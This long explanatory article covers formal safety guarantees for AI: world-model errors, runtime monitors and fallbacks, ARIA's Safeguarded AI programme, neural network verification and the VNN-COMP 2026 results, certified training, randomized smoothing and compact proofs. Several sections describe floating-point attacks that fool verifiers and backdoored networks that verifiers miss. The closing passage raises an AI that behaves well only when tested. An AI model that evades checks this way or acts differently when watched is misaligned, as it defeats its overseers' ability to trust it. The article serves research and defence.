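Yudkowsky hoped that proof would stop such risks from adding up over a million rewrites, because every rewrite would depend on the same few assumptions. But in a changing world, each step may bring a situation the world model does not cover, so the risks add up even though the proof is valid.

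The drone's specification allows a collision risk of 0.001 per flight, and the verifier proved that the risk on the first route was at most 0.0003. If the model has a 0.01 chance of being wrong during the flight, the real risk could be as high as 0.0103, about ten times the allowed risk. To keep the total within the specification, the chance of a model error would have to be at most 0.0007.

No proof can establish the value of e, because e describes how well the model matches the world. A proof about that match would need a second model that includes both, and that model might be wrong too. People have to estimate e from observations. To be 95% confident that e is below one in a million, they would need to observe about three million steps without an error, in conditions like those the AI will meet later. Those conditions may change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people driving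 more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them, so a record of a million safe miles may no longer apply.

A capable planner makes e even harder to estimate. Suppose the drone has 10,000 possible routes, and ten pass through a new crane that is missing from the model. Someone testing routes at random would find the model wrong on 0.1% of them. But if those ten are also the shortest, a planner looking for the shortest safe route will choose one of them every time. It will do this just by searching thoroughly, without knowing about the crane or aiming for a crash, and a better planner will find more of the places where the model underestimates the danger. Tests on ordinary routes may therefore greatly underestimate the risk of the routes an AI proposes.

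### Predicting less

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. This makes its predictions weaker, so they are less likely to be wrong. For a driverless car, the model could assume only that a pedestrian moves at up to 3 metres a second in any direction. Two seconds later the pedestrian could be anywhere within 6 metres of where they started, so the verifier checks that the car stays outside that circle. The proof doesn't depend on what the pedestrian wants or is looking at.

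The guarantee depends on the assumed limit on pedestrians' speed, which a running child could exceed. A limit of 10 metres a second would cover almost everyone, but it would widen the circle around each pedestrian to 20 metres, and a car that kept that far away from all of them could not use most streets.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose letting an AI act only for a limited period before someone verifies it again. This helps because the model can be checked against new observations between plans, and the AI stopped if they don't match. Splitting a long plan into shorter ones does not by itself improve the guarantee. With e at 0.001, a ten-step plan has at least a 99% chance of being safe, but for a thousand steps split into a hundred such plans, the guarantee is again only about 37%, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37.

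### Monitors and fallbacks

A computer can make such checks continuously. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, developed a method for machines whose software controls something physical, such as a robot or a car. It works roughly as follows:

1. Engineers prove that a model of the machine and its surroundings is safe.
2. The method derives a formula from the model that compares two successive measurements. The formula is true only if the model allows the change from one to the other, and this too has a proof.
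3. While the machine runs, a monitor evaluates the formula after each measurement. Another formula checks the controller's decisions before they take effect, so the controller itself can be unverified.
4. If a check fails, a simple fallback controller takes over.

The hot-water tank shows what a monitor adds to a shield. In the tank's model, at most 2 litres a second flow in through an open valve, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield never lets the program open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Suppose the valve opens at 93 litres and a fault raises the inflow to 3 litres a second. Over three seconds, the level would rise to 96, 99 and then 102 litres, exceeding the tank's 100-litre capacity. A monitor that measures the level every second would detect a rise of 3 litres after the first second, which is impossible in the model. The fallback could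 then close the valve at 96 litres, before the three seconds are up, at the expense of some extra wear.

The monitor might also detect the fault too late. If the fault began in the third second, the level would go from 93 to 95, 97 and 100, and the tank would be full by the time the monitor detected it. The engineers would need to leave an extra litre of space for this fault, and more for a worse one. Mitsch and Platzer's guarantee for the fallback similarly assumes a limit on how far the real system departs from the model. This limit is another claim about the world, although it may be much easier to justify than the original model.

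A monitor also relies on its sensors and checks only the quantities in the model. The Thule model included missiles but not the moon, so a monitor could have caught the mistake only if the echoes had behaved in a way that no missile's would. The fallback must also suit the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a driverless car's controller on the road would itself be dangerous. They suggest a backup system with a more modest specification and weaker assumptions about the surroundings. It might only have to stop the car at the roadside.

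Later work dealt with a smaller gap, between the exact numbers in a proof and the rounded numbers in a computer. In *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, Rose Bohrer and colleagues combined a safety proof of the model with proofs about interval arithmetic, which represents each number by a range that contains it. Their system, VeriPhy, produces verified programs that a controller can run. In 2019 they published a related safety net for robots that drive between marked points.

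### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The main practical test of guaranteed safe AI has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA that Dalrymple designed and initially directed. According to Ammann, the original plan, published in early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. One group of researchers would develop the mathematics and software, another would receive £18 million to train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results to problems such as running energy networks and planning clinical trials.

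ARIA cancelled the £18 million strand in November 2025 and put the money into the mathematical tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the strand was meant to create, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants. He said ARIA's conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged.

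A second cancellation mattered more for the question of world models. ARIA had funded a first round of projects on physical applications and planned a larger second round, which it dropped in 2026. According to the programme page, now under Ammann's direction, the projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chatbot. This assumed that companies might not make the most dangerous kinds of AI openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers false. A gatekeeper can limit what an AI does for people who use it through the gatekeeper, but it can't stop anyone from using a similar AI without one.

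According to the revised plan of May 2026, the direction changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann therefore wants to use AI and formal verification to make society harder to attack, starting with software. Dalrymple's leading idea had been a verified firewall to protect the internet connections used by power grids and water systems. There was good evidence that such work could succeed, because verified components including seL4 had withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in an earlier American military research programme. The tests were on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

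By December 2026, Ammann's team was accepting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The funded groups will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each finished system. These attacks are a useful check on the proofs' assumptions because the attackers don't have to stay within the model.

The results from the earlier projects are mostly preparatory. Ammann lists 22 theory projects to define common languages for world models, specifications and certificates. In April 2026 two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper on combining Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, rather like energy, that keeps falling as a system settles, and finding one proves that the system is stable. Combining the functions for a large system's parts could make it possible to verify the system piece by piece.

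In one applied project, a team led by the start-up HASH studied how AI could make medicine supply chains more reliable. Ammann reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, identified promising uses, and is now working with companies to build and test systems. This is progress in making a world model, but it doesn't yet show how often the model is wrong or whether a gatekeeper that used it would prevent harm.

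ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand because AI was improving quickly, which if anything makes proofs easier to find, and the assumption it abandoned was about who would have access to dangerous AI. None of its stated reasons was that world models had proved too inaccurate, so the decisions changed the programme's priorities but did not refute guaranteed safe AI. They did postpone experiments that could have tested the critics' objections, and they moved the programme towards software, where the gap between model and world is smallest. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

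## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

A gatekeeper treats the AI that proposes actions as a black box, but some researchers try to prove properties of the trained network itself. This is possible in principle because the network is a fixed mathematical function once training ends, but it has no specification of what it should do. Most of this work therefore focuses on one modest property: that a small change to the input does not change the network's answer.

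### Adversarial examples

This property became the standard one because of a discovery in 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer. For an image x and a wrong label l, they approximately solved this problem:

```
minimise the size of r
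such that the network gives x + r the label l
```

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reports that, for every network and image tested, a barely visible change to the image could make the network misclassify it. The network labelled every picture in one altered set "ostrich". The paper calls such inputs adversarial examples. Some of them also fooled networks with a different design or different training images, so the problem was not specific to one network.

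Random testing would rarely have revealed the problem. When Szegedy and colleagues added enough random noise to handwritten digits to make them hardly readable, the network still read about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large made it misread every digit.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such examples arise because networks behave too much like linear functions, in which many tiny changes add up. A typical photograph in these experiments consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number ranges from 0 to 1, and a linear function multiplies each by 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Shifting every number by 1/255 in the direction that increases the total raises it by about 5.9, although no single change is visible.

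Goodfellow and his co-authors also added adversarial examples to the training data, a method known as adversarial training. It has been the most successful of many practical defences. But Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke most such defences. When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed, so researchers began to look for proofs.

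### Local robustness

Let F(x) be the label that a network gives to input x. The network is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if:

```
for every input x′:  if distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, then F(x′) = F(x)
```

Two kinds of distance are common. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so an L∞ radius of 2/255 allows every value in a picture to move by up to two steps. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 radius of 1 allows one value to change by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. Radii of the two kinds are not comparable. Moving all 150,528 numbers in a photograph by one step gives an L2 distance of about 1.5.

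This specification uses the network's own answer at x as the standard for nearby inputs, so no one has to define an ostrich. It covers infinitely many inputs, but only those close to x, and it can hold even if the answer at x is wrong.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the networks in this research use a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Here is a tiny network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

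```
y = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2) + 0.3
```

Suppose the network answers "cat" if y is positive and "dog" otherwise. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, y is 0.3, so the answer is "cat". Proving local robustness at this point with an L∞ radius of 0.1 means showing that y stays positive whenever x1 is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 is between −0.1 and 0.1.

The simplest method calculates a range for each quantity in turn. Both x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and ReLU leaves them unchanged. Therefore:

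```
lowest y  = 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1
highest y = 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.3 =  0.7
```

The range includes negative numbers, so this calculation proves nothing. It fails because it treats the two ReLUs as independent. The lowest value would require x1 to be 0.9 in the first ReLU and 1.1 in the second at the same time.

A better method keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. Both ReLUs receive positive numbers throughout the region, so:

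```
y = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) + 0.3 = 0.3 − 2 × x2
```

Now x1 cancels out, and y lies between 0.1 and 0.5. This proves that the answer is "cat" everywhere in the region.

Verifiers apply the same idea to large networks, calculating bounds layer by layer, which is known as bound propagation. It becomes less exact when a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, because no single linear formula then describes its output. The verifier instead encloses the output between two straight lines. Suppose x1 may range from −0.5 to 0.5 in the same network, and x2 again from −0.1 to 0.1. The input z to each ReLU then lies between −0.6 and 0.6, and in that range:

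```
0.5z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.3
```

Using the lower line for the first ReLU and the upper line for the second proves only that y is at least −x2, which can be as low as −0.1. No other pair of straight lines gives a better bound here, so the method again fails to prove that y is positive.

Both methods are sound, but they are incomplete, which means that they may fail to prove robustness even when it holds.

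### Splitting into cases

A complete method always reaches an answer if it has enough time. It does so by treating each ReLU's two possibilities separately. For the wider region there are four cases:

| x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 | Formula for y | y is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 0.3 − 2 × x2 | 0.1 |
| Positive | Negative | 0.3 + (x1 − x2) | 0.3 |
| Negative | Positive | 0.3 − (x1 + x2) | 0.1 |
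| Negative | Negative | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the third case x1 is smaller than x2, so x1 + x2 is less than 0.2. Since y is positive in all four cases, the network is robust throughout the wider region, which the straight lines could not show.

Two ReLUs give four cases, but 300 give about 2 × 10^90, so a practical method has to avoid checking most of them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapted the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, to search for an input that breaks the property. The program first allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, then repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only if it has to repair it five times. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough to settle all the others.

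The best tools now combine bound propagation with splitting, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The method is called branch and bound, and the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, works roughly as follows:

1. It encloses each uncertain ReLU between straight lines and adjusts their slopes to get the best bound on the output.
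2. If the bound proves the property, it stops.
3. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, for example by assuming that one ReLU's input is positive in one half and negative in the other.
4. It calculates new bounds for each half using that assumption, discards any half it has proved, and splits the rest again.

Graphics processors make this fast because they can calculate bounds for many cases at once.

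### Why no method is always fast

Katz and colleagues proved that the exact problem is NP-complete, by showing that a network can encode a famous hard problem called 3-SAT. That problem gives a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three yes-or-no statements to be true, and asks whether all the conditions can hold at once. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, a single ReLU can test one condition:

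```
1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))
```

The result is 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 otherwise. To negate a statement, the network replaces a with 1 − a. The network then adds up the results for all n conditions, and the total reaches n only if every condition holds. Anyone who could always tell whether the total can reach n could therefore solve 3-SAT. Inputs can also be fractions, so the full proof uses extra ReLUs to exclude values that are not close to 0 or 1.

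Most computer scientists believe that no method solves every 3-SAT problem quickly. If they are right, no complete verifier can be fast on every network, although many networks may be easy to verify.

A counterexample is also easier to check than a proof that none exists. It is a certificate, because anyone can run the network on it and see the wrong answer, whereas the proof may have to cover millions of cases.

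### The ACAS Xu networks

The first realistic system on which complete verification succeeded was ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table of scores for possible advice took up more than 2 GB, which might be too much for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

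Because these inputs have physical meanings, Katz and colleagues could state properties for whole regions of inputs instead of the neighbourhood of one input. For example, they proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. For another network, they tried to prove that if the aircraft are far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the new advice is either the same or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found a counterexample, which confirmed a fault that engineers had already seen in simulations and planned to correct by retraining.

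In 2017, proving one property for 41 networks took more than four days of computing, and the program ran out of time on four others. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 of the standard ACAS Xu questions, each within a 116-second limit. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

Having only five inputs makes verification much easier. A verifier can divide the region into smaller boxes, and engineers can describe a dangerous encounter by giving a range for each input. A photograph has thousands of inputs, and no set of ranges describes all pictures of a stop sign. Even with five inputs, some properties of the whole input space are hard to prove. Global robustness, for example, requires every pair of nearby inputs to get similar scores. Proving it means comparing two copies of the network, and Katz and colleagues managed this only for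 small networks. The ACAS Xu theorems also cover only the advice, while the safety of the aircraft depends on how they move after receiving it.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest between verifiers. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main part of the 2026 contest had 3,373 questions in 24 sets. The year before, it had 16 sets, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the questions, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, came a close second.

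The following selection shows how much the results depend on the kind of network and question:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for chatbot messages | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

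Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, were harder to verify than VGG-16, the largest network. Some of the VGG-16 questions allowed only one pixel to change, while the transformer questions allowed every pixel to change by 1/255 and excluded images that a simple method could verify. Transformers also multiply computed values by each other, which makes tight bounds harder to calculate. The transformers tested had only two or three layers because larger ones would have been too hard to verify.

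The tool can settle a question either by proving that a network is robust or by finding a counterexample. The chatbot filters are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. The tool checked whether a filter's answer stays the same across regions that each contain several rewordings of a sentence. In 662 of the 1,080 regions, it found a point where the answer was wrong.

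A verifier can also make mistakes. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they usually can't check a claimed proof, so they accept it unless another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. Nobody found a counterexample, but ACT received ten penalties in other parts of the contest, so its perfect score is weak evidence that all 200 properties hold. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or an invalid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN received one, in a set of questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

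Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer running the network rounds numbers, so the verifier's result may differ from the network's when an output is very close to the boundary between two labels. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### Training networks to be provable

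Verifiers do much better on networks trained with verification in mind. Certified training calculates bounds on each label's score over a whole region around a training example, then adjusts the network's weights so that the right label scores highest even in the worst case those bounds allow.

Certified training can help because it favours networks that simple range calculations can prove robust. Range calculations failed on the tiny network because its two ReLUs nearly cancelled each other out. A network that computed 0.3 − 2 × x2 directly would give the same answers near x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and the simplest range calculation would prove it robust.

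The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness within a stated radius. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also reports accuracy under attack, the share of images on which a strong attack fails to produce a wrong answer. The true share of robust, correct answers lies between the two, because a verifier may fail to prove robustness that exists and an attack may miss a counterexample.

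The 2026 competition included six networks made with recent certified training methods. CIFAR-10 is a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has slightly larger ones in 200 classes. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images:

| Images and L∞ radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
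| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Certified networks are much less accurate than networks trained only for accuracy, which label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At a radius of 8/255, which is still a small change to a picture, the certified networks get more than 40% of unaltered images wrong, and the verifier can guarantee only about a third of all their answers. At 2/255, the wide network has higher ordinary accuracy than the standard network but lower certified accuracy, perhaps only because the verifier ran out of time on one image in seven. If all those images were robust, the wide network's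 certified accuracy would be about 75%.

Progress is gradual. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes training a network to imitate one that has already been adversarially trained. The gains are similar to those of the best recent methods, but training or verification takes longer. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the paper reports that a different approach based on Lipschitz constants gives the best results.

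### Networks that cannot change quickly

A network's Lipschitz constant K is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. If an output y is positive and K is known, the output cannot reach 0 until the input has moved by at least y/K. This distance is a certified radius, meaning that any smaller change to the input provably cannot change the answer.

In the tiny network, the first layer turns x1 and x2 into x1 − x2 and x1 + x2, which multiplies every L2 distance by √2. A ReLU never increases a distance, and the final subtraction multiplies it by at most √2. So K is at most √2 × √2 = 2. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where y is 0.3, the certified radius is:

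```
0.3 / 2 = 0.15
```

This is the best possible result, because y does fall to 0 when x2 reaches 0.15.

In a deep network, multiplying the layers' constants usually gives a much worse estimate. If each of 50 layers could double some distance, the product would be about 10^15, even though there may be no single change that every layer doubles. The certified radius would then be too small to be useful. Researchers therefore build networks from layers that preserve distances, as rotations do. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that running such a network once is enough to get a certificate, with no search through cases.

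Until recently most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They found a way to keep the layers distance-preserving during training with less computation. They also replaced the usual filters, which combine neighbouring pixels, with simple shifts of the image. They based this change on a theorem that, under certain conditions, such a filter preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign. At an L2 radius of 1, certified accuracy was up to 8 percentage points higher than for earlier Lipschitz networks.

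LipNeXt is far larger than any network in the 2026 competition, but the method works only for networks designed this way from the start. Hu and colleagues avoided the attention layers of ordinary transformers because there is no simple way to control the layers' Lipschitz constants.

### Randomized smoothing

A network's size and design matter much less if the proof never looks inside it. In randomized smoothing, Cohen and colleagues build a new classifier around an existing network:

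1. Add random noise to every number in the input. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on the noisy input and record the label.
3. Repeat this many times and answer with the most common label.

Let pA be the probability that the network gives the most common label to a noisy input, and pB the probability of the next most common label. The theorem guarantees that the new classifier's answer is the same for every input within an L2 distance R, where:

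```
R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))
```

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, then:

```
R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16
```

The theorem holds because moving the input also moves the cloud of noisy inputs around it, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues found the network that makes the leading label's probability fall fastest. With two labels, that network's boundary between them is flat and at right angles to the movement. Even with this network, the probability in this example falls only from 99% to about 63% when the input moves by 1, and it reaches 50% at 1.16. They also proved that pA and pB alone cannot justify a larger radius.

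Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so people estimate it from a sample, and the certificate holds only with a stated level of confidence. Suppose the network gives the same label to all 10,000 noisy copies of an image. Then pA is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is about 1.60 when σ is 0.5. There is up to a 0.1% chance that this bound on pA is too high, in which case the certificate may be false. The radius grows slowly with the number of samples, and 100,000 copies with the same label would raise it only to 1.91.

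The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may still have adversarial examples close to the same image, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the network on many noisy copies of each input. Certification also takes a lot of computation. The experiments in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 10,000 samples to calculate each radius and covered 250 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

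In 2019, smoothing was the only certified method that worked on full-size ImageNet images. Certified accuracy was 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise, so ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at the smaller radius to 44% at the larger one.

Later researchers used a diffusion model, the kind that generates pictures, to remove much of the noise before classifying the image. The theorem still applies because it makes no assumptions about the network, so the denoiser and classifier can be treated as one network. Denoising also lets people use a classifier that was never trained on noisy images. However, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that errors in the denoiser's estimate of the noise slightly distort the image that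 reaches the classifier. They trained the classifier on the noise that misled it most, which gave the best certified accuracy yet for L2 changes on ImageNet and two smaller datasets.

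## What do robustness proofs leave out, and can wider properties be proved?

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN certified 66% of 10,000 test images for one CIFAR-10 network. The proofs cover only those 6,600 images and images very close to them. The result is only statistical evidence about new images, like an ordinary test result.

A verifier could instead check each new picture as it arrives. But new pictures have no labels, so the verifier can show only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is right.

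### Certificates for wrong answers

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that for this reason certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign so that a network classifies it as a speed-limit sign. If the altered picture lies far enough inside the "speed limit" region, a verifier will certify the wrong answer, and the certificate will look just like one for an unaltered picture. Attacked pictures may tend to have smaller certified radii, but no theorem guarantees this.

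An extreme case is a classifier that outputs "cat" at random 75% of the time, regardless of the picture. With σ at 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every picture a certified radius of about 0.34.

Certificates can even help an attacker. Someone who knows the certified radius can skip all smaller changes, since none will work, and try only larger ones. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted people to see certificates. They also worry that a company with a "guaranteed" model will neglect its other defences.

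Many harmless-looking changes fall outside the radius too. If a photograph 224 pixels high has a sharp vertical edge between black and white, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 224 pixels, or 672 colour values, by the full range. The L2 distance is √672, or about 26, whereas Cohen and colleagues certified ImageNet pictures up to a distance of about 3. The certificate also doesn't cover an attack that plants a hidden trigger in the network during training.

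Defenders of certification accept that the guarantee is narrow. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that stability under small changes is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters, and that certificates end the cycle in which each new attack breaks the last defence. They do end it for the attacks they cover, which no amount of testing could do, but attackers can use other kinds. A certificate adds most to security when something else, such as the design of the system, limits attackers to small changes.

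### Rounding errors

Rounding can also make a verifier wrong about the network as it actually runs. With about seven digits of precision, for example, a computer that works out

```
100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000
```

from left to right loses the 1 in the first step and gets 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. Different programs for running the same network add numbers in different orders, so they can give slightly different outputs.

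Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these differences into an attack. They dimmed a picture until a complete verifier could only just prove the network robust around it. They then found the nearby picture on which the network came closest to a wrong answer, and made random changes of about one part in five million to it, looking for one where rounding made the network answer wrongly. They tried this on 64 pictures with five standard ways of running each network, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a wrong answer that the verifier had "proved" impossible.

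An honest user will rarely meet a picture so close to the boundary, but the danger is greater when the network itself comes from someone untrustworthy. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed networks whose real robustness was radically different from what a leading verifier calculated. They could also give any network a backdoor that changed its behaviour in response to a secret trigger, and the verifier missed it completely. A sum like the one above can make this possible by acting as a switch that is on in exact arithmetic and off in the real computer.

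Proving robustness for a slightly larger radius than necessary is not a reliable fix, because a hostile designer can magnify the rounding errors. Some verifiers widen every range to allow for rounding, but the allowance has to suit the program that runs the network. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), differences between a full-precision model and its deployed version can invalidate the results of every sound verifier its authors know of. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network to coarsely spaced numbers, so that the verifier and the computer can get exactly the same results. Few researchers had studied how to train such networks to be robust.

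### A proof about every input

A wider proof would cover all of a network's possible inputs instead of only those close to a few examples. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project by Theorem's founders, the researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They then tried to prove a lower limit on each one's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

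The obvious proof is to run the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, a number that grows exponentially with input length. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of a network's weights to work out what algorithm it has learned. All 151 networks had learned roughly the same algorithm. The network gives each integer about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, then copies the one that gets the most attention.

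This structure lets the proof skip most inputs. Suppose the input is 10, 20, 50, 30. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the network correctly answers 50 for simpler inputs such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30, it must also answer 50 for the original. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. It also assumes that the order of the numbers always has the worst possible effect, which loses some accuracy but saves further work.

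Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation and check fewer cases. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these:

| Proof | Proved accuracy (average) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Consider only two of those numbers at a time | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with cruder bounds | 34.9% | 2 million |

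The cruder bounds use the worst case for each part of a sum separately, which introduces the same error as in the simple range calculation on the tiny "cat" and "dog" network. Avoiding much of this error doubled the proved accuracy with almost no downside.

The explanation also affected how much accuracy the shorter proofs could prove. Some of them treated the attention pattern as depending only on the size of each number. Even with proofs of the same length, the provable accuracy was higher for networks that came closer to this pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations of networks, because a good explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound.

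### Unexplained noise

The main obstacle was the part of the network that nobody could explain. After Gross and colleagues described the main pattern in each table of weights, small leftovers remained that looked like random noise. These mostly cancel out in the real network, but a proof can't assume that without a reason, so it has to allow for the worst case.

The worst-case total error can be far larger than the typical one. If 10,000 errors of 0.001 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, but if they all have the same sign, it is 10. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the tables that determine attention, the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy they could prove was too low to be useful. The errors can grow further with each added layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often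 no short explanation of why the errors cancel, in which case no short proof would exist either.

Their networks had one layer and an exactly specified task, so the results are far from a guarantee about a chatbot. But the trade-off they measured suggests that people can have short proofs about a network only to the extent that they understand it, and that imperfect understanding makes the proofs much longer.

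### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project and which Christiano now runs, has developed this idea as "heuristic arguments". A heuristic argument treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. Unlike a proven bound, the resulting estimate may be wrong, and it can be revised when someone finds a better argument.

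ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an AI's output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10^18. Measuring this by running the AI on random inputs would take about 10^18 attempts, whereas measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million. However, if the same unusual inputs trigger all three conditions, the real chance could be one in a million, a trillion times higher, so an accurate estimate depends on understanding how the conditions are related.

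ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", a word it has not formally defined. Roughly, it means that people derive the estimates from a network's structure, without assuming that its unseen behaviour resembles what they have seen. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Someone relying on samples would conclude that the average is close to 1. Someone using ARC's method would count those 100 cases and keep assuming 0 for the rest, until someone explained why the output should be 1. This caution is useful because an AI that behaves well whenever people test it could behave differently elsewhere.

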